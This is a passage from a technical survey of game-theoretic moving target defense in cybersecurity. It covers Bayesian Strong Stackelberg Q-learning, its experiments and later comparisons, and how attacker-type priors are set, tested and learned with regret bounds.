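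## Learning the policy from a simulator

Value iteration needs every payoff and transition probability in advance. Sengupta and Kambhampati think it is unrealistic to expect security experts to supply these. An expert may not know how much a switch slows a website down, or how often a difficult exploit works, but can find out by trying both on a test system. Sengupta and Kambhampati therefore propose Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning (BSS-Q), in which the leader learns by playing against simulated followers. The modeller still has to supply the prior, the states, the available actions and a simulator.

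### The algorithm, line by line

Q-learning is a standard trial-and-error learning method. The learner keeps a table that estimates the total discounted payoff from each action in each state, and adjusts one entry after every step. BSS-Q keeps two tables for each follower type $i$. The entry $Q^{\mathcal D,i}(s,k,j)$ estimates the leader's total discounted payoff if it takes action $k$ in state $s$ while type $i$ takes action $j$. The entry $Q^i(s,k,j)$ estimates type $i$'s total discounted payoff in the same case. These entries are learned estimates of the stage-game payoffs $R^i_{kj}(s)$ and $C^i_{kj}(s)$ from the last section.

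The leader begins by choosing every action with equal probability. Each episode starts in a randomly chosen state and repeats the following steps until the game ends or reaches a maximum length:

1. **Draw a type.** The algorithm draws type $i$ from the prior $\theta_s$ for the current state.
2. **Choose the actions.** The leader draws an action from its current policy, and type $i$ takes its current best reply. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the algorithm tries a random action instead.
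3. **Run the simulator.** It returns the two payoffs, $r^{\mathcal D}$ and $r^i$, and the next state $s'$.
4. **Update the leader's table for that type:**
$$Q^{\mathcal D,i}(s,k,j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{\mathcal D,i}(s,k,j) + \alpha\,\big[r^{\mathcal D} + \gamma V^{\mathcal D}(s')\big].$$
5. **Update the type's own table:**
$$Q^{i}(s,k,j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{i}(s,k,j) + \alpha\,\big[r^{i} + \gamma V^{i}(s')\big].$$
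6. **Re-solve the stage game.** A one-state solver takes the tables of all the types in state $s$ and finds a new policy for the leader, new replies for every type and new values for everyone.

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new result moves the old estimate. The previous section covered when we can expect this procedure to converge.

Step 6 includes every type, although only one has just acted. The two-target example shows why. Suppose the leader's tables are correct, so it guards A with probability $p = 3/4$. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.6 and attacks sometimes fail. Type 1 attacks A while the guard is at B, but the attack fails and both players get 0. The leader's entry for this outcome moves from −4 to 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6, and type 1's entry moves from 3 to 1.2.

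Type 1's attacks on A now look much less harmful, so the leader wants to guard B more often. If it re-solves the whole stage game, it chooses $p = 1/3$ and expects −0.87. If it assumes that type 2 will keep attacking B, it chooses $p = 0$ and expects −0.80. But type 2 would then switch to A, and according to the leader's own tables the result would be −2.80.

Learning rates are usually small so that a single failed attack does not change the policy this much. Sengupta and Kambhampati used a rate of 0.06 in one experiment, and at that rate the same failure would move $p$ only from 0.75 to 0.74.

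The learner must solve an NP-hard problem at every step, but in Sengupta and Kambhampati's tests a mixed-integer program solved each stage game within a second, even with more than 300 attacks. The fastest solvers for security games don't help, because they rely on a known payoff structure that a half-learned table may not have. Solving only once every few steps would be quicker, but Sengupta and Kambhampati consider it less reliable, since the other types' replies may change in between.

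### Why the leader has to simulate the attacker

Step 5 uses the attacker's payoff, which a real attacker would not reveal. Earlier learning algorithms for several players often assumed that the learner could see it. This is reasonable if the players' payoffs are exact opposites or identical, because the leader can then work out the attacker's payoff from its own, but it can't do so in other games.

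A simulated attacker avoids this problem, because the simulator can determine whether an attack succeeded and score it. It can also generate as many attacks as the algorithm needs, whereas a defender can't practically wait for thousands of real ones. But someone has to choose the scoring rule. If the simulator awards points for damage and real attackers want to remain unnoticed, the leader will learn to defend against the wrong attackers, however long it trains.

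### Moving target defense

Both of Sengupta and Kambhampati's experiments are about moving target defense, the problem that led to the BSMG. In moving target defense, an operator has to decide what to change, when to change it and how to choose the next configuration. In the experiments, the set of configurations is given and the operator chooses from it at regular intervals. The leader's policy determines how the operator makes each choice.

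Attackers could predict a fixed rotation, so the operator has to randomize, even though each switch may cause downtime, slow responses or lost requests.

### The web application experiment

The first experiment uses the web application from the first section, with its four configurations and three attacker types. The database hacker has 269 possible attacks, the script kiddie 34 and the mainstream hacker 48. The attacks come from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. If an attack works on the configuration the operator has just deployed, the attacker's payoff is the flaw's published impact score. The penalty for switching is larger between configurations that have less in common.

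Sengupta and Kambhampati ran six trials with a discount factor of 0.8. The algorithm explored with probability 0.1 at first, falling to 0.05. They compared it with four other defenders:

- **Uniform random** chooses every configuration with equal probability.
- **The fixed optimum** is the 2017 solution of Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, which uses the same probabilities in every state.
- **The bandit learner** adapts an earlier algorithm that learns which actions pay best by trying them. It weights results by the prior but does not anticipate how attackers will react to its policy.
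- **Bayesian Nash Q-learning** looks for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in each stage game instead of a commitment.

The paper numbers the states 0 to 3. The best possible reward is 0, which means no damage and no switching cost.

| Defender | States 0 and 1 | States 2 and 3 | Mean time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BSS-Q** | Better than uniform random | Best of all, with rewards close to 0 | 151 seconds |
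| **Bandit learner** | About as good as BSS-Q | Worse than BSS-Q | 225 seconds |
| **Fixed optimum** | Never enters these states | Worse than BSS-Q | 84 seconds |
| **Uniform random** | Worse than BSS-Q | Worse than BSS-Q | 84 seconds |
| **Bayesian Nash Q-learning** | No result | No result | Over 3,600 seconds |

The bandit learner did badly in state 3 because each time the attackers found a good reply to the configuration it used most, it switched to another, and they changed their attacks again. Even uniform random did better there, since it uses no configuration more than the others for attackers to exploit. This is the experiment's best evidence that a learner should anticipate the attackers' replies during learning.

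The rewards close to 0 need more caution. In BSS-Q, the simulated attackers choose their replies from tables that they are still learning, so an attacker that has never tried its best exploit won't use it. In one trial, the leader's reward in state 1 dropped at about episode 70, which Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute to two attacker types discovering powerful attacks. Before then, the policy had looked safer than it was. A stricter test would freeze the learned policy and run it against attackers who already know the payoffs of all their attacks.

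The game is also fairly easy. Only the leader's actions affect the transitions, so the attackers' estimates of future values, which caused most of the problems in the last section, don't affect their choices. The prior is the same in every state, so the experiment doesn't test priors that vary by state. Since the simulator already contains all the payoffs, value iteration could have found the exact optimal policy. Sengupta and Kambhampati don't report that benchmark, so the results show which defender did best but not how close it came to the optimum.

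In the second version of the experiment, where costly switches sometimes fail, BSS-Q again beat uniform random, and beat the bandit learner in three of the four states. Sengupta and Kambhampati left out the fixed optimum, which is designed to move between only two configurations.

### The intrusion-detection experiment

The second experiment does let the attacker influence the next state. The attacker begins with ordinary user access to a server on the public side of a cloud network, and the game ends if it gains administrator access to the file server. Each of the four states, including this final one, describes which machine the attacker has reached and what it can do there. In the other three states, the defender deploys one intrusion detection system or none, while the attacker chooses an exploit.

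If the defender detects the exploit, it earns a reward based on how much effort the attack took. If not, the intruder gains access to another machine or greater control of the current one, and the defender suffers the damage. Detection also has a drawback, because monitoring the network uses bandwidth and monitoring a machine uses its memory and processor.

Sengupta and Kambhampati ran ten trials of 100 episodes each. BSS-Q beat both uniform random and the bandit learner in at least one of the three non-final states. The bandit learner earned consistently low rewards in two of those states. Nash Q-learning, which is practical in this smaller game, did slightly worse than BSS-Q in one state and about the same elsewhere. Sengupta and Kambhampati think the game's several Nash equilibria sometimes disrupted its learning.

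This game has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't test the Bayesian part of the method, which handles uncertainty about the attacker's type. BSS-Q does work here, even though the corrected convergence result doesn't cover this game, but one small network isn't enough to tell how often the algorithm would fail in such games.

Both experiments train and test the defender in the same simulator, so it never meets an attack missing from its list or an attacker whose aims differ from those it trained against. In the web application, the attacker types also arrive with exactly the probabilities that the defender assumes. Sengupta and Kambhampati leave more realistic tests for later work, such as sending actual attacks to a running web server and measuring the requests lost during a switch.

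### Tests by other researchers

*Moving Target Defense under Uncertainty for Web Applications* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2022) introduces a much simpler method, FPL-MTD, and compares it with BSS-Q. The defender keeps an estimate of how well each configuration has performed. At each step, it adds random noise to the estimates, subtracts the cost of switching and chooses the configuration with the highest result. Occasionally it picks one at random instead. The defender needs to know its switching costs and see its losses, but needs no information about attackers or flaws.

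On randomly generated web applications, FPL-MTD did about as well as the fixed optimum, but BSS-Q did worse. Viswanathan and colleagues blame slow learning, since BSS-Q had not converged after 25 episodes of training.

*Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023), a longer version of the work, gave BSS-Q more training. It also added FPL-MaxMin, a method for defenders who know the flaws, the attacker types and the prior. FPL-MaxMin estimates the damage from each type's attacks and assumes that each type will choose the most damaging one.

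| | Original web application | Larger random applications |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 4 | 10 to 20 |
| Attacker types | 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Flaws | Just under 300 | 500 to 800 |
| BSS-Q training | 100 episodes | 50 episodes |
| Result | No clear winner | Fixed optimum beats BSS-Q; both FPL methods roughly match the fixed optimum |

The results for the original application support one of Sengupta and Kambhampati's criticisms. The fixed optimum switched configurations about 500 times in 1,000 steps and did poorly because of the switching cost. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that two of the four configurations had far fewer flaws than the others, which makes this application easy to learn. The 2020 experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems with many configurations of similar quality.

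In the larger applications, Viswanathan and colleagues trained BSS-Q for only 50 episodes of ten steps, or 500 updates, because each update requires solving an optimization problem that takes too long in large games. With ten configurations and 500 flaws, the leader's tables have at least 50,000 entries if some type can exploit each flaw, and each update changes only one of them. At least 99% of the entries would therefore still have their starting values at the end of training. So the result shows that BSS-Q is slow to train, but not that the policy it would eventually learn is worse.

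The attackers in these tests were also weaker than those in a BSMG. The "best response" attacker responded to how often the defender had used each configuration overall, whereas a BSMG attacker knows the defender's probabilities in each state. This matters because FPL-MTD avoids costly switches. An attacker who noticed this could guess that the defender would probably keep its current configuration, but one who looked only at overall frequencies would miss the pattern.

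The FPL methods also learn from real attacks, while BSS-Q trains before the system goes online. A new website could use FPL-MTD without knowing anything about its attackers, but it would suffer some attacks while the method learned. BSS-Q avoids those losses if its simulator is accurate. Viswanathan and colleagues list the flaws, the attacker types and both sides' payoffs as things BSS-Q must know in advance. Sengupta and Kambhampati say the algorithm learns the payoffs, but it can do so only because somebody has put them into the simulator.

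### Defense methods since 2024

*A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling* (Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar, 2024) keeps the states of a BSMG but drops the attackers' payoffs. The defender uses the attacks it has seen to estimate how often each type attacks, then solves an ordinary planning problem as if those frequencies were fixed. The model is factored, meaning it describes a configuration by its parts, such as its language and database, instead of treating each combination as a separate item. This keeps the problem manageable when there are many combinations. Unlike FPL-MTD, the method accounts for how a switch will affect later costs.

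They tested it on a web application with the same four pairings of language and database, and on a network where the defender could take either of two machines offline. Each test ran ten times for 1,000 steps. In the first scenario for each system, an unfamiliar attacker dominated between steps 330 and 660. In the second, attackers estimated the defender's policy from its past choices and used whichever attack would do the most harm. The table shows how much more the factored method earned than each alternative. The epsilon-greedy defender usually chooses the action with the best record so far and sometimes tries another at random.

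| Test | Gain over FPL-MTD | Gain over epsilon-greedy | Gain over uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web application, unfamiliar attacker** | 13% | 34% | 56% |
| **Web application, most harmful attacks** | 15% | 20% | 52% |
| **Network, unfamiliar attacker** | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| **Network, most harmful attacks** | 26% | 12% | 26% |

In the web application, the unfamiliar attacker could not harm the combination of Python and PostgreSQL. The factored method switched to it quickly, while the others were slower to switch because of the switching cost. A policy trained in advance with BSS-Q would not have responded to the change unless the operator noticed it and trained a new policy.

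However, Bose and colleagues did not test their method against BSS-Q, and the percentages are hard to compare with other results because each step's reward includes a constant of 200. The constant affects every percentage but not the ranking. For example, a defender that earns 150 a step instead of 133 gains 13%, but without the constant, its losses fall from 67 to 50, or by 25%.

The factored method also had more information than FPL-MTD. Its inputs included how often each familiar type's attacks succeed, how much damage they do, and, after each attack, which type was responsible. FPL-MTD used only its own losses. Some of the gain may therefore come from better information rather than better planning.

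Against the most harmful attacks on the network, FPL-MTD earned about the same as uniform random. Like the bandit learner in 2020, it gained little from learning when the attackers were adapting too. Bose and colleagues also prove that no defender can be safe from every adaptive attacker. They measure a defender by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single configuration throughout. An attacker could choose one configuration and, if the defender starts with it, punish the defender at every later step. The defender would find this out only after making a first choice it can't undo. So for any defense, some attacker of this kind makes the regret grow in proportion to the number of steps.

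*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives a similar example with two attacker types and two targets. An adversary chooses the order in which the types arrive and how intensely they attack, so that past observations keep misleading the defender. The defender's regret again grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A BSMG rules out such an adversary by assuming that nature draws the types at random from a prior that the leader knows.

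Li and Zheng, in *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks*, look for a compromise between training in advance and learning during real attacks. They note that existing methods usually assume a known type of attacker. As Bose and colleagues describe it, Li and Zheng's defender first trains on known attack scenarios and then adapts briefly to the real attacker. Training is simpler than in BSS-Q because the method assumes that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, which turns the game into a planning problem for one player. An earlier section describes a related method that Li and colleagues use for federated learning.

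Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, address the cost of computing the best commitment. Their defender guards one of several targets at each step, and its choice depends on what both players did at the previous step. They use a zero-determinant strategy, which forces the long-run average payoffs of the defender, $\bar u_d$, and the attacker, $\bar u_a$, into a fixed relationship:

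$$\alpha\,\bar u_d + \beta\,\bar u_a + c = 0.$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are numbers the defender chooses ($\alpha$ is no longer a learning rate), and the relationship holds whatever the attacker does. For instance, if the leader in the two-target example always guards A with probability 3/4, type 1 averages 0.75 whether it attacks A, B or a mixture of the two.

Cheng and colleagues give an exact condition for such strategies to exist and show that the most a defender can earn with them equals the strong Stackelberg equilibrium value. Their algorithm takes far less computation than finding that equilibrium, but it can't always reach the same payoff. It also requires known payoffs and a single type of attacker. In the two-target example, $p = 3/4$ fixes type 1's payoff but not type 2's, which is 0.25 from attacking A and 1.5 from attacking B. A defender facing several types would need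 a strategy that controls all their payoffs at once, or would have to accept controlling only some of them.

Other recent work applies the prior to new decisions or assumes that less of the state is observable. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) uses a prior over attacker types to decide where to place honeypots, which are decoy machines that lure intruders.

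*CyGym* (2025) simulates a network whose full state neither side can see, which makes the game a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). The attacker can probe or exploit machines, while the defender has six kinds of action, including running detectors, resetting machines and changing the network's layout. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) also has hidden states. Its two players take turns learning a best response to each other, aiming for a Nash equilibrium. In its model, the attacker's best policy is to keep probing a machine until its belief passes a threshold. These models are closer to real intrusions, in which an attacker may not know whether an exploit has worked.

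## Setting the prior and testing it

A simulator can supply payoffs and transition probabilities, but the modeller still has to list the attacker types and say how likely each one is. These choices can change the leader's policy as much as the payoffs do, and they often rest on weaker evidence.

### Listing the types

In the later version of their paper on web applications, Vadlamudi and colleagues give each attacker type a name, a probability, and a level of expertise from 0 to 10 in each technology it can attack. For example, the script kiddie has expertise of 4 in PHP and MySQL, while the database hacker has 10 in MySQL and 8 in PostgreSQL. A program then searches the National Vulnerability Database and assigns each type the flaws that affect a technology it knows and have an exploitability score no higher than its expertise.

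The recipe mistakenly treats a high exploitability score as a sign of difficulty, when higher scores mean a flaw is easier to exploit. As a result, the script kiddie cannot use the easiest attacks. Bose and colleagues use the score correctly when they divide it by ten to get an attack's chance of success. Comparing expertise with 10 minus the score would correct the recipe.

Each extra type makes the stage games harder to solve, so it helps to know when two types can be treated as one. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) count two types as distinct if, in some situation, no single policy is the leader's best against both. Types 1 and 2 in the two-target example are distinct, because the best policy is $p = 3/4$ against type 1 and $p = 1/3$ against type 2. An attacker who values A at 6 and B at 2 is not distinct from type 1, because it switches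 targets at the same value of $p$.

In a BSMG, this test can merge types that should stay separate. Suppose a third type has the same preferences as type 1 but does ten times as much damage. The leader's best policy against either one alone is $p = 3/4$, so the test merges them. But if all the other attackers are type 2, $p = 3/4$ is the best policy only when the probability of type 1 is above 1/3. With the more damaging type in place of type 1, that threshold falls to about 0.05. It is safer to merge two types only if they reply to every policy in the same way and do the same damage.

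The prior should also be based on how many attacks each type makes, rather than how many attackers are of that type, because it gives the probability that the next attack comes from each type. If nine amateurs each attack once a year and one professional attacks 21 times a year, the professional should get a probability of 0.7.

### Where published priors came from

Vadlamudi and colleagues rely on a domain expert to set the probabilities, and call it a strong assumption that anyone can specify them accurately. Their own numbers changed considerably between the first and later versions of the paper. The last row of the table shows the starting probabilities in Bose and colleagues' web application test.

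| | Database hacker | Mainstream hacker | Script kiddie | Nation state | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vadlamudi and colleagues, first version** | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |
| **Vadlamudi and colleagues, later version** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | – | – |
| **Bose and colleagues** | 0.35 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.15 |

The later version swapped the probabilities of the database hacker and the mainstream hacker and removed the nation state. Bose and colleagues then used the same three numbers as that version, with an unknown attacker in place of the script kiddie. Sengupta and Kambhampati also took their prior from the earlier web application work. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) gives the defender a prior over attacker types, on the grounds that a defender may have some knowledge of them. The reused numbers therefore provide little evidence about which attackers a real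 website faces.

### What a wrong prior costs

In the two-target example, as long as $p$ is between 1/3 and 3/4, the leader's expected payoff is

$$-4\theta + (6\theta - 2)\,p .$$

This rises with $p$ if $\theta$ is above 1/3 and falls if $\theta$ is below it, so the best policy jumps from $p = 1/3$ to $p = 3/4$ as $\theta$ rises past 1/3.

| True $\theta$ | Payoff from $p = 1/3$ | Payoff from $p = 3/4$ | Cost of choosing the wrong one |
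|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | −1.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | −1.07 | −1.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | −1.27 | −1.35 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | −1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.67 | −1.25 | 0.42 |
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.00 | 1.67 |

A leader who believes that $\theta$ is 0.5 when it is really 0.2 plays $p = 3/4$ and gets −1.40, but could have got −1.07. A larger error can be harmless. Mistaking 0.5 for 0.9 doesn't lower the payoff, because the best policy is the same for both. If the leader mistakes 0.32 for 0.35, the policy changes completely but the payoff falls by only 0.03, because the two policies are almost equally good at that point.

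The same pattern holds in any one-step game. The leader's expected payoff from a fixed policy $x$ is a weighted average over the types, so it is linear in $\theta$. The value of the game is the highest of all these linear functions:

$$V(\theta) = \max_x \sum_i \theta(i)\, U^{\mathcal D}\big(x, q_i(x)\big).$$

A maximum of linear functions is convex and continuous, so $V$ never jumps. The policy can jump, because a small change in $\theta$ may make a different function the highest. If the leader's payoffs span a range of $B$ and it uses the estimate $\hat\theta$, the error costs at most

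$$B \sum_i \big|\theta(i) - \hat\theta(i)\big| .$$

Convexity also means that learning more about the attacker before committing can't lower the leader's average payoff. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, and an intelligence report will change it to either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The leader would then get −1.07 or −1.10, an average of −1.08, compared with −1.25 without the report.

A table in the first version of Vadlamudi and colleagues' paper shows the same shape. It covers two attacker types, database hackers and nation states. The defender's value is −0.38 when every attacker is a nation state and rises only to −0.34 when a fifth are database hackers. Each further fifth adds about 0.33, and the value reaches 1.00 when all are database hackers.

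In a game with several states, the best policy can jump at a different value of $\theta$ in each state. In the two-state version of the two-target example, where moving the guard carries a penalty of 2, the best policy jumps at $\theta = 0.09$ after guarding A and at $\theta = 0.53$ after guarding B. An estimate of $\theta = 0.5$ is well away from the jump in the one-step game but very close to one in the two-state game. Errors also recur at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.8, a loss of 0.33 per step adds up to 1.67.

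### Testing one type at a time

Vadlamudi and colleagues propose a test to find which probabilities matter most. It raises or lowers one type's probability by some percentage and adjusts the others in proportion. For example, doubling the script kiddie's probability from 0.15 to 0.30 lowers the database hacker's from 0.35 to 0.29 and the mainstream hacker's from 0.50 to 0.41. The test then compares $R_o$, the payoff from the old policy under the new probabilities, with $R_n$, the best possible payoff under them:

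$$\text{normalized loss} = \frac{R_n - R_o}{R_n}.$$

In the later version of the paper, errors in the probability of the database hacker or the mainstream hacker caused no loss, because these types' attacks stayed the same. Underestimating the probability of the script kiddie changed the result, even though that type has the fewest attacks and the lowest probability. The average normalized loss over 60 tests was 0.061, compared with 0.88 for a defender who chose configurations uniformly at random.

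The test has two weaknesses. First, it changes each probability by at most 100%, so it never raises a probability of 0.05 above 0.10 and would not reveal the effect of underestimating the probability of a nation-state attacker tenfold. Second, the formula is unreliable when payoffs are negative or close to zero. Vadlamudi and colleagues say the loss is never negative, but in the two-target example with $\theta = 0.2$, the formula gives −0.31 for a leader who plays $p = 3/4$. The plain difference $R_n - R_o$ avoids this second problem. A better test is to vary each probability from 0 to 1, find where the policy changes, and judge whether the true value could plausibly be on the other side of that point.

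### Committing when the prior is doubtful

If the modeller can't rule out values on the other side, the leader can choose the policy with the best guaranteed payoff. Let $C$ be the set of priors it considers possible. The leader then solves

$$\max_x \; \min_{\theta \in C} \; \sum_i \theta(i)\, U^{\mathcal D}\big(x, q_i(x)\big).$$

If $C$ contains every prior, this protects the leader against whichever type is worst for it. In the two-target example, the leader expects to lose $4(1-p)$ to type 1 and $2p$ to type 2. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, so the leader's expected payoff is −1.33 whatever $\theta$ is. Neither type is indifferent at $p = 2/3$, so a small error in carrying out the policy won't make either type switch targets.

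A leader might instead want to minimize its regret, the gap between what it gets and what it could have got by knowing $\theta$. The best choice is then $p = 0.61$, which keeps the gap to 0.56 or less.

| Aim | $p$ | Payoff if $\theta = 0$ | Payoff if $\theta = 0.5$ | Payoff if $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average payoff for $\theta = 0.5$ | 0.75 | −1.50 | −1.25 | −1.00 |
| Best guaranteed payoff | 0.67 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
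| Smallest possible regret | 0.61 | −1.22 | −1.39 | −1.56 |

A smaller set of priors often makes such caution unnecessary. If the modeller is sure that $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.7, the ordinary policy, $p = 3/4$, gives the best guarantee. If $\theta$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, $p = 1/3$ does. The best choice is $p = 2/3$ only when the range includes values on both sides of 1/3. Since the leader's payoff is linear in $\theta$, a solver only has to check the extreme points of the set. The computation can still be hard, because Letchford's hardness result for guarantees against every type applies when $C$ contains every prior.

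The modeller may also be wrong about a type's payoffs. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) proposes committing to the policy that does best against the least favorable payoffs in a given range. If each payoff has its own interval, the integer program is about as large as the ordinary one. Suppose $\theta = 1/2$ and type 1 values A at between 2 and 4 instead of exactly 3. If the true value is below 3 and the leader plays $p = 3/4$, type 1 chooses B and the leader gets −1.5. Playing $p = 2/3$ guarantees the leader −1.33.

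*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) protects the leader against followers who choose any action nearly as good for them as their best one. If type 1 will accept a loss of up to 0.1, the leader has to keep $p$ just below 0.725, which gives it −1.28. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that in almost all games, if the best commitment is a mixed strategy, a follower who accepts a small loss can impose a much larger one on the leader. According to *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), other researchers have developed commitments that allow for uncertainty about the distribution of followers' payoffs.

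### When the list leaves out a type

None of these methods helps if the modeller never listed the attacker's type. One remedy is to add a type whose gains are exactly the leader's losses, and give it a small probability $\varepsilon$. This covers an attacker with unknown aims by assuming the worst. In the two-target example with the other two types equally likely, the extra type changes the policy only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/3, and the best choice is then $p = 2/3$. If type 1 makes up only a fifth of the remaining attackers, the threshold falls to 1/6. Even this type can only choose attacks that are already in the model, so it can't represent a break-in through a third target that nobody has thought of.

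Bose and colleagues instead include an "unknown" category and estimate its frequency from real attacks. The defender puts an attack in this category if it doesn't recognize the attacker or can't calculate the loss. Until it learns more, the defender assumes such attackers nearly always succeed and do serious damage wherever they can attack.

To estimate frequencies, the defender counts successful attacks by each type, separately for each configuration and switching action. A skilled type succeeds more often, so it would be overrepresented in a simple count. Bose and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the success rate:

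$$\hat P(i \mid s, k) \;\propto\; \frac{n_i(s,k)}{\mu_i(s,k)} .$$

Here $n_i(s,k)$ is the count for type $i$ in state $s$ after action $k$, and $\mu_i(s,k)$ is that type's success rate against the resulting configuration. For example, mainstream hackers succeed 32% of the time against PHP and MySQL, and database hackers 70% of the time. If a defender has recorded 16 successes by mainstream hackers and 21 by database hackers, the two types probably made about 50 and 30 attempts respectively, so mainstream hackers are the more common type even though they had fewer successes.

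The method also gives less weight to old attacks to follow changes. In the experiments, Bose and colleagues halve every count at each step, so the newest successful attack in a count outweighs all the earlier ones combined. This helps explain why their defender adapted so quickly when the unknown attacker's share rose from 15% to 90%. In a stable environment, however, the estimates would keep swinging with the latest attack. A modeller who expects slow change should discount old attacks more slowly.

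### Learning how common each type is

A leader that faces a new attacker each round can also start without a prior and learn one. Researchers measure such a leader by its total regret over $T$ rounds, compared with always playing the best policy $x^*$ for the true prior:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, U_\theta(x^*) - U_\theta(x_t) \,\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the policy in round $t$ and $U_\theta(x)$ is the leader's expected payoff. A leader that plays $p = 3/4$ forever when $\theta$ is 0.2 has a regret of $0.33\,T$. A no-regret method is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, then a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times as much regret.

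*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Gerson Personnat and colleagues, assumes that the leader knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are. Each attacker cares only about the current round. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, by Matteo Bollini and colleagues, drops the assumption that the leader knows the payoffs. The table shows their results for one attacker per round, ignoring constant factors. There are $K$ types with $n$ actions each, and the leader has $m$ actions.

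| What the leader knows about the types | What it sees after each round | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The attacker's type | The smaller of $\sqrt{KT}$ and $\sqrt{mT\log(KnT)}$ |
| Payoffs | Only the attack | The smaller of $K\sqrt{T}\log T$ and $\sqrt{K^m n^{2m}\, m\,T\log T}$ |
| Nothing | The attack and the attacker's type | About $K^2\sqrt{T}$, if $m$ is fixed |
| Nothing | Only the attack | Can be exponential in the number of bits needed to write the payoffs |

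**Known payoffs, visible types.** In every round, the leader plays the best policy for the type frequencies it has seen so far. After $t$ rounds, the error in those frequencies is typically about $\sqrt{K/t}$. The bound on the loss from a wrong prior limits that round's loss to a similar amount, which adds up to about $\sqrt{KT}$ over $T$ rounds. The other bound in the table comes from estimating each policy's payoff directly, which is easier when there are many types and few leader actions.

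In most games, the leader will do better than this. If $\theta$ is 0.2 in the two-target example, the leader makes a mistake only when type 1's observed share is above 1/3. The probability of a mistake is below 5% after 85 attacks, and it falls fast enough that the leader's expected regret stays below 10 however long it plays. The problem is hardest when $\theta$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$ away from 1/3. The leader then can't reliably tell within $T$ rounds whether $\theta$ is above or below 1/3, and each mistake adds about $1/\sqrt{T}$ to its regret, for a total of about $\sqrt{T}$. Personnat and colleagues prove that no method can avoid regret of this order in every game.

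**Known payoffs, hidden types.** A leader that sees only attacks may have to experiment. In the two-target example, an attack on A reveals type 1 when $p$ is between 1/3 and 3/4. If $p$ is higher, both types attack B and the leader learns nothing about $\theta$. Within a region of policies where no type changes its reply, every policy produces the same mix of attacks, so attacks seen under one policy help the leader evaluate the others. In Personnat and colleagues' method, the leader picks in each round the region with the highest sum of estimated payoff and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the leader returns to that region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, and so can the regret. A second method avoids this by treating the type probabilities as unknown weights in a linear formula for the payoff.

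Bollini and colleagues show that learning can be infeasible when the leader doesn't know the payoffs and sees only the attacks, not the attackers' types. They construct games in which every type takes the one action that benefits the leader, provided the leader's policy falls in a tiny region. Every policy outside this region produces the same feedback, so the leader can only keep guessing. If each payoff takes $b$ bits to write, the region has about $4^b$ possible locations, and the regret is of the same order. With 32-bit payoffs, that is about $2^{64}$.

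This is a worst case, and the two-target example is much easier. As $p$ rises, the share of attacks on A drops at 1/3 and again at 3/4, so a patient leader could find both points without knowing anyone's type. In other games, one type might switch from A to B at the point where an equally common type switches from B to A. The overall mix of attacks would not change, so the leader would miss both switches.

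**Unknown payoffs, visible types.** If the leader does learn each attacker's type, Bollini and colleagues have a no-regret method. It works in stages and halves its margin of error $\epsilon$ after each one:

1. It plays any remaining policy for about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to estimate how common each type is, and sets aside types with a probability below roughly $\epsilon$.
2. It works out where each of the other types changes its reply. To see how a type replies to a policy, the leader repeats the policy until that type appears.
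3. It discards every policy that is clearly worse than the best one.

Policies that survive a stage have regret of at most about $K\epsilon$ per round. The next stage lasts about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, so its regret is about $K/\epsilon$, and the total over all stages grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Setting rare types aside keeps the stages short, since the leader would otherwise wait a long time for them to appear. The proof assumes that all payoffs are between 0 and 1. If a rare type can do a thousand times as much damage as the others, scaling payoffs to that range makes ordinary losses tiny, and $\epsilon$ has to become very small before the method can distinguish policies by those losses.

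### When the order of attackers is not random

Both papers assume that each attacker's type is an independent random draw. A returning attacker could mislead the leader, as *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) discusses. An adversary that controls the order in which attackers arrive can also mislead the leader, even if every attacker acts honestly.

Suppose that in the two-target example, type 2 arrives whenever the leader is about to play $p = 3/4$, and type 1 arrives whenever it is about to play $p = 1/3$. Type 1's share of past attacks then stays close to 1/3, and the leader keeps switching to the wrong policy. The leader averages −1.89 per round, while any fixed policy between 1/3 and 3/4 would average −1.33. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* builds its misleading sequence in a similar way, by keeping the past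 payoffs of two strategies almost equal.

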